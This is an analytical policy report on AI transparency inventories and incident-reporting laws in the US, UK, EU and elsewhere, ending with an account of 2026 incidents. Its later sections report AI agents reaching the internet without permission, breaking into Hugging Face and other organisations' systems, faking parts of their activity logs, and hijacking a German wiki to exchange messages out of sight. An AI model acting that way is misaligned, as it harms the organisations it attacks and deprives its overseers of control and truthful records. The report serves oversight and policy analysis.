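An agency can list a system and still say little about it. Das and colleagues matched each system's entries from one year to the next and found four reasons an answer might disappear, all of which look the same in the latest file: OMB dropped the question, the agency moved the system to a category exempt from the question, the agency left a required answer blank, or the system changed.

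The second reason is that agencies can lawfully avoid some questions by changing how they class a system. They must answer questions about testing, monitoring and appeals only for deployed systems that they class as "high-impact", meaning that the output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Of 272 matched systems in the equivalent categories in 2024, 44 were no longer classed as high-impact in 2025. Agencies had to justify 16 of these changes because they had used a label for systems that the rules presume to be high-impact. They moved the other 28 to the ordinary category, which requires no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them.

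Where agencies did have to justify that label, they often used stock phrases. The Justice Department used the same sentence for all 32 of its systems in the group.

Agencies left blank some questions they had previously answered well. In 2024 the Department of Veterans Affairs described the data behind its Care Assessment Needs Score in detail, including medical conditions, race and age. In 2025 it left those questions blank, with no sign that the system had changed. Das and colleagues recommend separate labels for a required answer that is missing, a pending update, a requirement that has ended, and an answer that must legally stay secret. Adding these labels would take very little effort, because the agency already knows which one applies.

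### Britain's recording standard

The UK asks for a record of each tool instead of a yearly inventory. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template in which a public body explains what a tool does, why the body uses it and who is responsible for it. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024, and later for other national bodies that deal directly with the public. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with people directly.

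Departments were slow to comply. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that the public collection held only nine records, and that no Whitehall department had added one since the standard became compulsory. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, admitted that the public sector hadn't taken transparency seriously enough, and his department said more records were coming. By January 2025 there were 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, and the collection has grown since.

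Britain also had a second list, a 2023 survey by the National Audit Office, but it was less useful. In it, 32 of 87 public bodies said they had deployed AI. Many of their tools may have been internal and so not covered by the standard. The survey therefore suggests that records were missing, but it can't show which bodies should have published them.

Departments can withhold a record, or part of one, on grounds similar to those in freedom of information law, such as national security or preventing crime. The Department for Work and Pensions, for example, has argued that details of its fraud-detection models would help fraudsters. An outsider who finds no record for a tool can't tell whether the department has withheld the record, hasn't finished it or never started it.

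### The closed part of the EU database

The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, provides for a public database of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Companies that supply these systems must register them, and public authorities must also register the ones they use.

Systems for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section with shorter entries. Only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read it, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish how many entries it holds. If a border agency uses software to score travellers for risk, the public sees no entry whether or not the agency registered it. The supervising authority can check whether the software is registered, but only if it learns about the software in some other way.

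The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These systems appear in neither section, so when a system is missing, even the supervisor may be unable to tell whether it is exempt or should have been listed.

The Act is stricter than the American rules on one point. If a supplier thinks its system is too harmless to count as high-risk, even though it belongs to a listed category, the supplier must still register it and summarise its reasons. Under this rule, the 18 American systems that left the high-impact category without explanation would have needed one.

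The Act also requires some figures about very sensitive police work. Where police use live facial recognition in public places, national authorities must report on this use to the Commission each year, and the Commission must publish a report based on the combined figures.

### Exemptions, counts and "no AI" notices

An exemption for a whole organisation is easy to interpret. The Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) cites the law that exempts the department from the inventory and says it had no waivers from the government's AI safety practices to report. Readers learn nothing about the department's systems, but they know not to expect a list. Exemptions for single systems inside a civilian agency are harder to interpret because outsiders don't know which systems they cover.

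A published count of withheld systems would help outsiders judge whether an agency has wrongly omitted any. Suppose journalists discover five systems that a police agency uses but hasn't listed. If the agency said it withheld three, it must have wrongly omitted at least two. If it said it withheld 40, secrecy could explain all five. A count is therefore most informative when it is small, or when the agency breaks it down by the reason for withholding.

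OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) briefly required US agencies to publish yearly totals of the AI uses they withheld, and the Defense Department to do the same for its own. In April 2025, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* replaced the policy behind that rule. The new guidance calls for a public number only when an agency has waived a safety practice for a system it withholds. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department now tells readers that legal restrictions kept some information out of its inventory of 315 entries, but readers can't tell from such a general note how many systems are missing.

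The "no AI" notice is a kind of nil return, and the housing department's statement shows that it can be ambiguous. The earlier survey had found AI there, so the department had stopped using it, defined AI differently, or was wrong. Such notices are also becoming hard to believe, because 37 of 45 agencies in the 2025 file on commercial AI products named Microsoft Copilot, an assistant built into ordinary office software. A notice would be more useful if it said which office had checked and when.

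### Auditors who can see both lists

An auditor with access can compare an agency's public inventory with the AI it uses. The inspector general for Homeland Security did this and found that the department had initially left out 66 uses, including a facial recognition system, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the inventories of 23 civilian agencies and told 15 agencies to correct theirs.

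Giving outsiders access leaves open who decides what is secret. When GAO found significant omissions in the Justice Department's AI inventory, the department answered that the programmes were "sensitive". *Expand the AI Use Case Inventory* (2024), a recommendation to the US government on police use of AI, objects that the department could make that decision without outside oversight. It accepts that police must keep some information secret, mostly where disclosure could seriously undermine an investigation or put people in danger. That would justify hiding how a tool works in a particular case more often than hiding that the police have it.

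Auditors can also report publicly on secret work. The Defense Department's inspector general published *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), a redacted review of how the department governs its AI. But audits are occasional, and an inventory can become inaccurate again the following year.

People without access have fewer options. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) looks for signs of AI-written text in documents that governments publish, a method that doesn't depend on what agencies admit. It may reveal which offices routinely draft with chatbots, but it can't detect a face-matching system or anything in a classified file.

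### The case against publishing even a count

Security agencies also have a reasonable argument for withholding the number. If a small agency's count of secret systems jumps from three to nine in one year, a foreign intelligence service learns that something has changed and may use the agency's budget to guess what. A count of zero can be worse, because it shows that the agency lacks a capability. US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they hold certain records, but this protects them only if they also refuse when they hold none.

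The argument is much weaker for a large department, because nobody would be surprised that it has secret systems. The department could also publish the figure a year late or as a range. Britain publishes yearly totals of interception warrants, which are at least as sensitive as a count of AI systems. The 2024 American rules called for totals from the Defense Department, so officials must have thought that some figures were safe to release.

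Publishing a range such as 1–49 instead of an exact count would hide the jump from three to nine, but it would also let the police agency cite secrecy as its reason for not disclosing any of the five systems that journalists found. The vaguer the count, the more outsiders have to rely on an auditor. If an agency can't safely publish any number, an auditor with security clearance could check its secret list every year and state publicly whether it was complete.

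## What AI incident-reporting laws require and publish

Few governments require AI developers to report incidents, and those that do have only just started. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026), and New York's law starts a year later. What a missing report means depends on who must report, which events count, where reports go and how quickly, what stays secret, and what happens to a company that files nothing.

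### California's four kinds of incident

SB 53's reporting duty covers every "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or changing or stealing them, "that results in death or bodily injury"
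- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury"
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

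Under California's SB 53, deception by the model is the only kind of incident that can count before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a developer's most capable model and nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft to California. The bill was originally broader. According to *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill's backers responded to opponents by limiting some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the resulting law did not cover last summer's hacks.

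A narrow definition limits what outsiders can learn from silence even if every company obeys. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance in a given year of seriously losing control of a model, and one such event in ten is bad enough to meet the definition. If the developer reported every event that met it and the state published every report, a year without one would lower an outsider's estimate only to 18.4%:

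0.18 ÷ 0.98 = 18.4%

The Act's whistleblower section uses a wider definition, which includes theft of model weights that leads to property damage, but only to help determine which employees the Act protects. The definition doesn't add to what the company must report.

### Deadlines and confidential filings in California

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority can be the police or another public safety agency, so the Office of Emergency Services may not be told first.

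The Act requires the reporting form to collect the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The form doesn't have to collect the date the developer discovered the incident. The 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so officials can't tell from the required answers alone whether a report is late.

California's public-records exemption for incident reports also covers summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its own models. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send these summaries to the office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets out in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public, according to the committee's analysis.

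The summaries are the closest thing California has to a nil return, because they are due whether or not anything went wrong and a large developer can be fined for not sending one. But they describe risks, so a developer could file all four in a year without mentioning an incident. Outsiders don't know which schedule each developer chose or whether its summaries arrived. It is also somewhat unclear whether a developer that carried out no assessment must send a summary, since the duty is to summarise "any" that exist.

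Under SB 53, the public can see that something is missing from the documents developers publish themselves, such as safety frameworks, but not from the incident file. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full text for five years.

### What California will publish in January

The Office of Emergency Services' first anonymised yearly report, due on 1 January 2027, will cover only the incidents it has reviewed.

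If the office's first report lists no incidents, readers will be able to nearly rule out the possibility that any developer filed an incident report that went unpublished. Some doubt would remain because the office might not have reviewed every incident report, and it must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. All the other causes of silence would remain possible. If the office's report lists one incident, readers won't know whose it was, so they will learn little about any particular developer.

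Members of the public can also report incidents through the same portal as developers. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. A victim's report that nobody reviews won't appear in the yearly total.

The attorney general starts a separate yearly report on the same date, covering warnings from employees who work on these risks. If the attorney general counted three warnings and the emergency office counted no incidents, readers would know that employees had seen something their companies had not reported. That alone wouldn't prove a violation because, as LawAI points out, the Act protects employees who warn of a serious danger from a catastrophic risk but doesn't require the company to report that danger to the emergency office.

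### Who can be fined in California

The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold face these fines. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the Act sets no fine for failing to report.

No developer has to report that a period passed without incidents. However, the Act bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. A large developer that knowingly and falsely announced "we had no critical safety incidents this quarter" would probably risk a fine. A developer that had no such incidents can therefore already say so in a statement that deserves more trust than ordinary publicity. If several did, customers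 could start asking the others why they hadn't.

California publishes no list of frontier developers. Outsiders can compile most of one, because large developers must publish a safety framework and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A smaller developer that uses its model only internally publishes neither. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, and it must consider, among other things, whether they are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer".

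The Act also lets the emergency office designate a federal law or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard instead, which need not require any report to California. The Act doesn't require the office to publish these declarations, so outsiders could easily overlook the possibility that a developer with no reports in California's files has reported all its incidents to the federal government.

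The legislature doesn't seem to have amended any of these reporting rules. CounselStack's copy of the reporting section still matched the enacted text in May 2026. OpenAI called for amendments in August (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a tougher bill he vetoed in 2024. An order can't change the definition of a critical safety incident, because that requires a new statute.

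### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers large developers and, since its amendment in 2026, uses much the same definitions as California's SB 53. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours to a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will issue yearly reports. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. As in California, a developer with no incidents to report doesn't have to file anything.

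The shorter deadline makes a missing report easier to interpret once an incident becomes public some other way. Suppose a newspaper shows that a developer discovered a critical safety incident on 1 March. The report would be overdue after 4 March in New York but not due until 16 March in California. Both deadlines run from when the developer notices the incident, so poor monitoring delays them.

New York also requires large developers to file ownership details with the office, which will give it a list of who must report to it. California's emergency office has to identify for itself which developers must report.

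Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Illinois laws passed in the spring session normally take effect the following January, unless they set another date. Dunne (2026) regards the Illinois law as the third in what looks like a deliberately coordinated set, with the same scope, definitions and core obligations as the laws in California and New York. It adds an independent audit of each developer's safety practices, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) calls a first among the states. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but its backers dropped the requirement.

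Auditors could tell whether a company hid incidents or failed to detect them if they compared its logs with the reports it filed, but not if they only checked whether it has a written procedure for incidents.

Once all three laws apply, a developer will owe several states a report on the same event, so outsiders can compare the states' totals. If New York's yearly total includes an incident and California's doesn't, either the developer forgot to file in California or the two states' offices treated the event differently. The comparison works well for catching forgotten reports, but it will often miss deliberate concealment, because a company hiding an incident would hide it from every state.

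KPMG notes that only a few companies may currently meet the thresholds for revenue and computing power. With so few developers, a state could easily publish a list of them and follow up on each missing document. But it would struggle to keep the company behind an incident anonymous, since any detail in a yearly report might identify it.

More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of an emerging consensus on frontier AI, although the consensus it describes centres on published safety frameworks.

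### Fixed deadlines in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has two main incident-reporting duties. Suppliers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, must report to the national authority that supervises the market. Companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk" must report to the European AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, required some suppliers of AI systems to report to the AI Office instead of national authorities.

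A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Harm to one person can be enough, so the list reaches far more events than California's.

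For general-purpose models, the Act requires a report "without undue delay" but doesn't give a number of days, so outsiders can't tell when a report is overdue. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) treats the missing deadline as a serious weakness because it leaves no clear point at which a company breaches the duty.

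The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they will comply, fills this gap with deadlines that start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
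| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must then send updates every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risks. It must also keep the records for at least five years. If thieves copied a model without hurting anyone, the company would therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days, but would not have to report it to California.

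A company that hasn't signed the Code still has the legal duty to report, but not these deadlines. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out in 2025. If Meta and a signatory each had a serious incident and didn't report it for three weeks, the signatory would clearly have missed its deadline, while Meta could argue that its delay was not undue.

The Code also defines near misses, but Schwab and colleagues find that reporting them depends heavily on the company's judgement. The company decides whether a near miss has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If so, it updates its safety documents, and the AI Office may learn about the event that way. If not, the AI Office has no reason to expect an update.

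The scope of the main duty is also uncertain. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that this uncertainty may lead to under-reporting, and argues for interpreting the duty in line with its purpose. A company that reads the law narrowly and one that had no incidents will both file nothing.

The EU does better than California on who must report. The Act requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of general-purpose models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to look up which companies have the duty. It also requires businesses and public bodies that identify a serious incident with a high-risk system they use to tell both the supplier and the national supervisor. The supervisor can then notice if the supplier never sends its own report. People who use a general-purpose model such as a chatbot have no equivalent duty, although the Code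 asks signatories to give them a way to report problems to the developer.

The public doesn't see the reports or get notice that one has arrived, and the Act doesn't require a yearly count of them. Even California publishes more than this. Companies also don't have to state that a period passed without an incident.

The EU's fines are much larger. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for missing reports or for misleading answers to its questions. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum is $300 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine for concealment is up to $30 million, compared with $100,000 in California. Few incidents cost so little to disclose that California's fine would affect the decision, but the EU's could affect it even for fairly large incidents.

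### Washington's requests

US federal law imposes no general duty to report dangerous AI behaviour. A company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it, unless the event involves a data breach, consumer harm or an effect on investors, or falls under an industry-specific rule (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Reuters).

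One of those existing rules is quite informative. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident, publicly and under its own name, within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, meaning that it matters to investors. The rule covers attacks on a company's own systems, so it applies to second reporters. If an AI agent hacked a listed bank, the bank would have to report the attack, not the agent's developer. A missing disclosure could mean that no incident occurred, that the company judged one immaterial, or that the Justice Department allowed a delay to protect national security or public safety.

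The White House went further in October 2026. Its new Super Intelligence Force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The government had therefore demanded immediate reports before deciding how to receive them. No federal law generally requires such reports, so it is also unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

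The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance on incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate advanced AI agents. The agencies use the term "super intelligence control incident" for cases where an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and that compromises the safeguards its operator set up to limit the task or keep humans in control. A case can meet this definition even if nobody outside the company is harmed or notices it.

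The definition of a control incident leaves out cases where an attacker caused the behaviour, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. If the attacker breaks into a computer system, the break-in may count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident instead. So someone may have misused a company's agents even if the company reports no control incidents.

The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for sharing incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, and strengthen their controls before restarting a system.

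These definitions cover much of what California's leave out, but the guidance is voluntary. Even with few reports, a voluntary system can tell outsiders more than a mandatory one with a very narrow trigger. In the earlier example, the chance of seriously losing control of a model was 20%. If developers volunteered reports of one such event in five and the agencies published every report, an outsider who saw no report would lower their estimate to 16.7%, compared with 18.4% under a perfectly obeyed version of SB 53. But the guidance sends reports only to the agencies, so the public's estimate stays at 20%.

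The legal risk Hoefer raises could keep even that fifth from arriving. A candid report explains what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. If the law lets a company say nothing, it has good reason to follow its lawyers' advice and stay silent.

California could, in principle, give the federal guidance some legal force by having its emergency office designate it. A developer that chose to follow the designated guidance and then failed to would be violating SB 53. To be designated, the guidance would have to count as at least as strict as California's own reporting rules, which is doubtful for a voluntary document.

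Merken and Scarcella note that the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is. A company could be penalized for falsely stating in public that no incident had occurred, but usually not for staying silent.

### Countries without a rule

In most other countries, nobody has to report AI incidents, so a missing report doesn't indicate that no incident occurred. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, Britain, India, Japan and Brazil. They looked for four parts of a working reporting duty: a body to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting.

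A review of 20 jurisdictions found 27 provisions that require or recommend some kind of incident reporting, and recorded 78 confirmed absences. Ten of the jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, although EU law imposes one in two of them, France and Germany. The other eight are Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates.

Of the 27 provisions, 19 give no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a fixed deadline. Outside the EU, no law in force requires companies that build general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Some provisions require reporting only within government. A Brazilian rule, for example, requires public bodies to report problems with generative AI in the courts within 72 hours. This produces a record, but no outside body is accountable for it.

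South Korea has binding rules for developers of very large models, but neither its AI law nor the decree that implements it creates a way to report serious incidents. The only incident-reporting provision Schwab and colleagues found there is in voluntary guidance for banks and other financial companies. That guidance is broader than most laws because it covers events that *may* happen. A draft rule for large models could fill part of the gap.

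India's plans for a national AI incident database separate reporting from punishment to encourage companies to report incidents. That may well bring in more reports and more lessons. But a company loses nothing by not reporting, so outsiders would learn very little from its absence from the database.

Other governments rely on reporting channels built for other kinds of incidents, such as cyberattacks, money laundering or leaks of personal data. An AI incident triggers a report only if it also qualifies as one of those. If a model evaded its developer's controls without leaking data or interrupting a service, the company might not have to report it to anyone, however alarming it was.

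China, which Schwab and colleagues left out because it has frontier developers, does require reports. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies that offer generative AI must tell the authorities about unlawful content and misuse by their users. Separate rules on synthetic media require "timely" reports. These duties exist mainly to control content, so little can be inferred from them about whether developers must report losing control of a model.

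*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation, compares 24 countries, including the United States and China. By the end of August 2026, only about a quarter had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds had them for monitoring risks. Many governments therefore monitor AI risks without a dependable way for companies to report incidents to them.

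The comparison rates countries on public information, so a government with an undisclosed confidential reporting channel would look as if it had none. Schwab and colleagues had a firmer basis for concluding that something was absent, because they read the laws and asked experts on each country to check the findings. But they excluded national security and defence rules, where a secret channel would be most likely.

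### Scores on the five tests

The table applies the five questions from the first section to each regime. Illinois's scores are based on its audits and the obligations it shares with the other states. "Partly" in the last column means that a false statement can bring a penalty, but nobody has to make the statement.

Of these regimes, the SEC's rule is the best at making public which companies have filed, although it was not designed for AI and covers only serious breaches at listed companies. None of the regimes requires a company to declare that it had no incidents.

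| Regime | Public knows who must report | Uneventful period declared | Fact of filing public | Someone else reports | False "nothing happened" punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Partly | No | No, only yearly totals | Partly: employees and the public may | Partly |
| New York, RAISE Act | Partly | No | No | Partly: the public may | Partly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Partly | No | No | Partly: auditors may find incidents | Partly |
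| EU, AI Act and Code | Yes, through a required list of models | No | No | Yes for high-risk systems, otherwise no | Partly |
| US federal guidance and White House demand | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| SEC breach rule | Yes, all listed companies | No | Yes | Partly: the developer may | Partly |

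## What the incidents of 2026 showed about reporting

In the summer and autumn of 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems or acted where they had no permission. Until then, outsiders had heard nothing, in some cases for months. The dates that have since come out show that the reasons for the silence varied.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

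The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Most dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The "agents" are models that carry out long tasks on their own.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents behave irregularly during training, and an internal team notices some of it in late May |
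| 27 June | Staff trace a security alert to a test of the models but let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | The agents cause an outage, and staff find that part of the research network is compromised |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8–13 July | Agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
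| 20 July | OpenAI links the alert to Hugging Face and tells the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish their reports |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew an AI agent had attacked it but not which model was behind the agent. By 20 July it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence, so OpenAI had little hope of hiding its part. In the earlier analysis of when a company gains from concealment, this is a case where the chance of detection is close to one. OpenAI's prompt disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what a company would do if it could keep an incident secret.

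On 31 July, senior European Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their incidents before these became public (Foo 2026, for Reuters). OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face only on 20 July, so it must have told the Commission that day or the next, slightly before the public found out. The officials described direct contact with the companies, which may not have included a formal incident report.

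OpenAI's first public account was incomplete. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but it didn't mention the signs from May and June, which it described in August. It then conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote "should have" instead of "could have".

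An internal team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission in May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much this mattered. A law whose reporting deadline runs from discovery therefore needs to say whose knowledge counts as discovery. Suppose a law had required OpenAI to report unauthorised internet access within 15 days. The report would have been due around 10 June, a month before the intrusion, if the internal team's knowledge counted, but not until early August, three weeks after the intrusion, if only the leaders' knowledge did.

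### What the outside investigators agreed to leave out

OpenAI let in three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days on its premises, and METR took no payment (METR, 2026). Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

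The investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, mostly the final week. They left out the events in May, the agents' later activity inside OpenAI's network, and how OpenAI handled its investigation. Mission Local reports that they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, thought they had done a good job but that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

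Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states these limits, so readers know not to treat the lack of findings about May as reassurance. It also states that, except where the text notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Without this statement, which works like a nil return for redactions, readers would have had to guess whether OpenAI had cut the worst parts.

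Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that OpenAI later dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood. Even if OpenAI is right, the next person in that job will probably be more careful about what they share with evaluators.

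### Two statements at the California hearing

At the hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law. Both statements could be true, since Snow was talking about an incident at one company and Bauer-Kahan about compliance by all of them.

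Snow was talking about a single event, which he could judge because OpenAI had already published an account of it. Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody has reported any of these from the hack. Bauer-Kahan's concern covered all companies and events, including events that nobody has disclosed, and she couldn't tell from a missing report whether a company had obeyed the law.

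She added that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators therefore expected few or no reports at first, so the absence of reports is weak evidence of either safety or noncompliance.

Snow's statement is also open to argument. The fourth kind of incident, deception by the model, doesn't require an injury. Mission Local, citing METR, reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. So whether the hack qualified may depend on whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is a matter of judgement. Snow spoke 16 days before the two detailed reports came out, but his office doesn't seem to have changed its view. It later told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity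 incident at an AI company reportable.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the hack.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and reviewed 141,006 test runs. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had got into the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

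Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in every 23,500, so it isn't surprising that nobody came across them by chance. But the review found them within two days, which means the evidence was easy enough to find for anyone who searched.

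A nil return would not have revealed the incidents any sooner. If one had been due on 15 July for the second quarter, Anthropic could have honestly signed a return that was wrong. OpenAI's would have been harder to judge, because its signatory might have known of no incident while a team elsewhere in the company knew about the agents' unauthorised internet access. Asking signatories to say what their company had searched would have helped in both cases. Anthropic would have had to admit that it hadn't reviewed its test records for this kind of event.

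Other disclosures followed. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during one of its own tests, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. Mission Local reports that by early September Meta had also disclosed unauthorised access to outside systems. Matias and Zhang (2026) note in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that these incidents at other firms had not previously been discovered or disclosed.

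So at least some of the earlier incidents went unreported because the companies didn't know about them. The evidence is mostly the companies' own statements, but Anthropic's account fits the fact that the victims of its incidents hadn't noticed either.

Congressman Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their permitted environment, and whether it had told any government body. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not addressed this question in its reply, or said whether the three incidents were the only ones.

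In its reply to Casar, Anthropic ignored a direct question about whether there had been other incidents. This looks worse than ordinary silence, because Anthropic knew that Casar was waiting for an answer and could have written "none". But that answer would have been unwise, because more incidents came to light in October, including at least one that Anthropic had not yet detected when it replied.

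### The German website

On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programming wiki and used it to exchange messages (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Outside researchers had found more than 15,000 edits on the wiki in late August while searching the internet for this kind of activity. They dated the first successful edit to 24 May, according to tbreak (2026).

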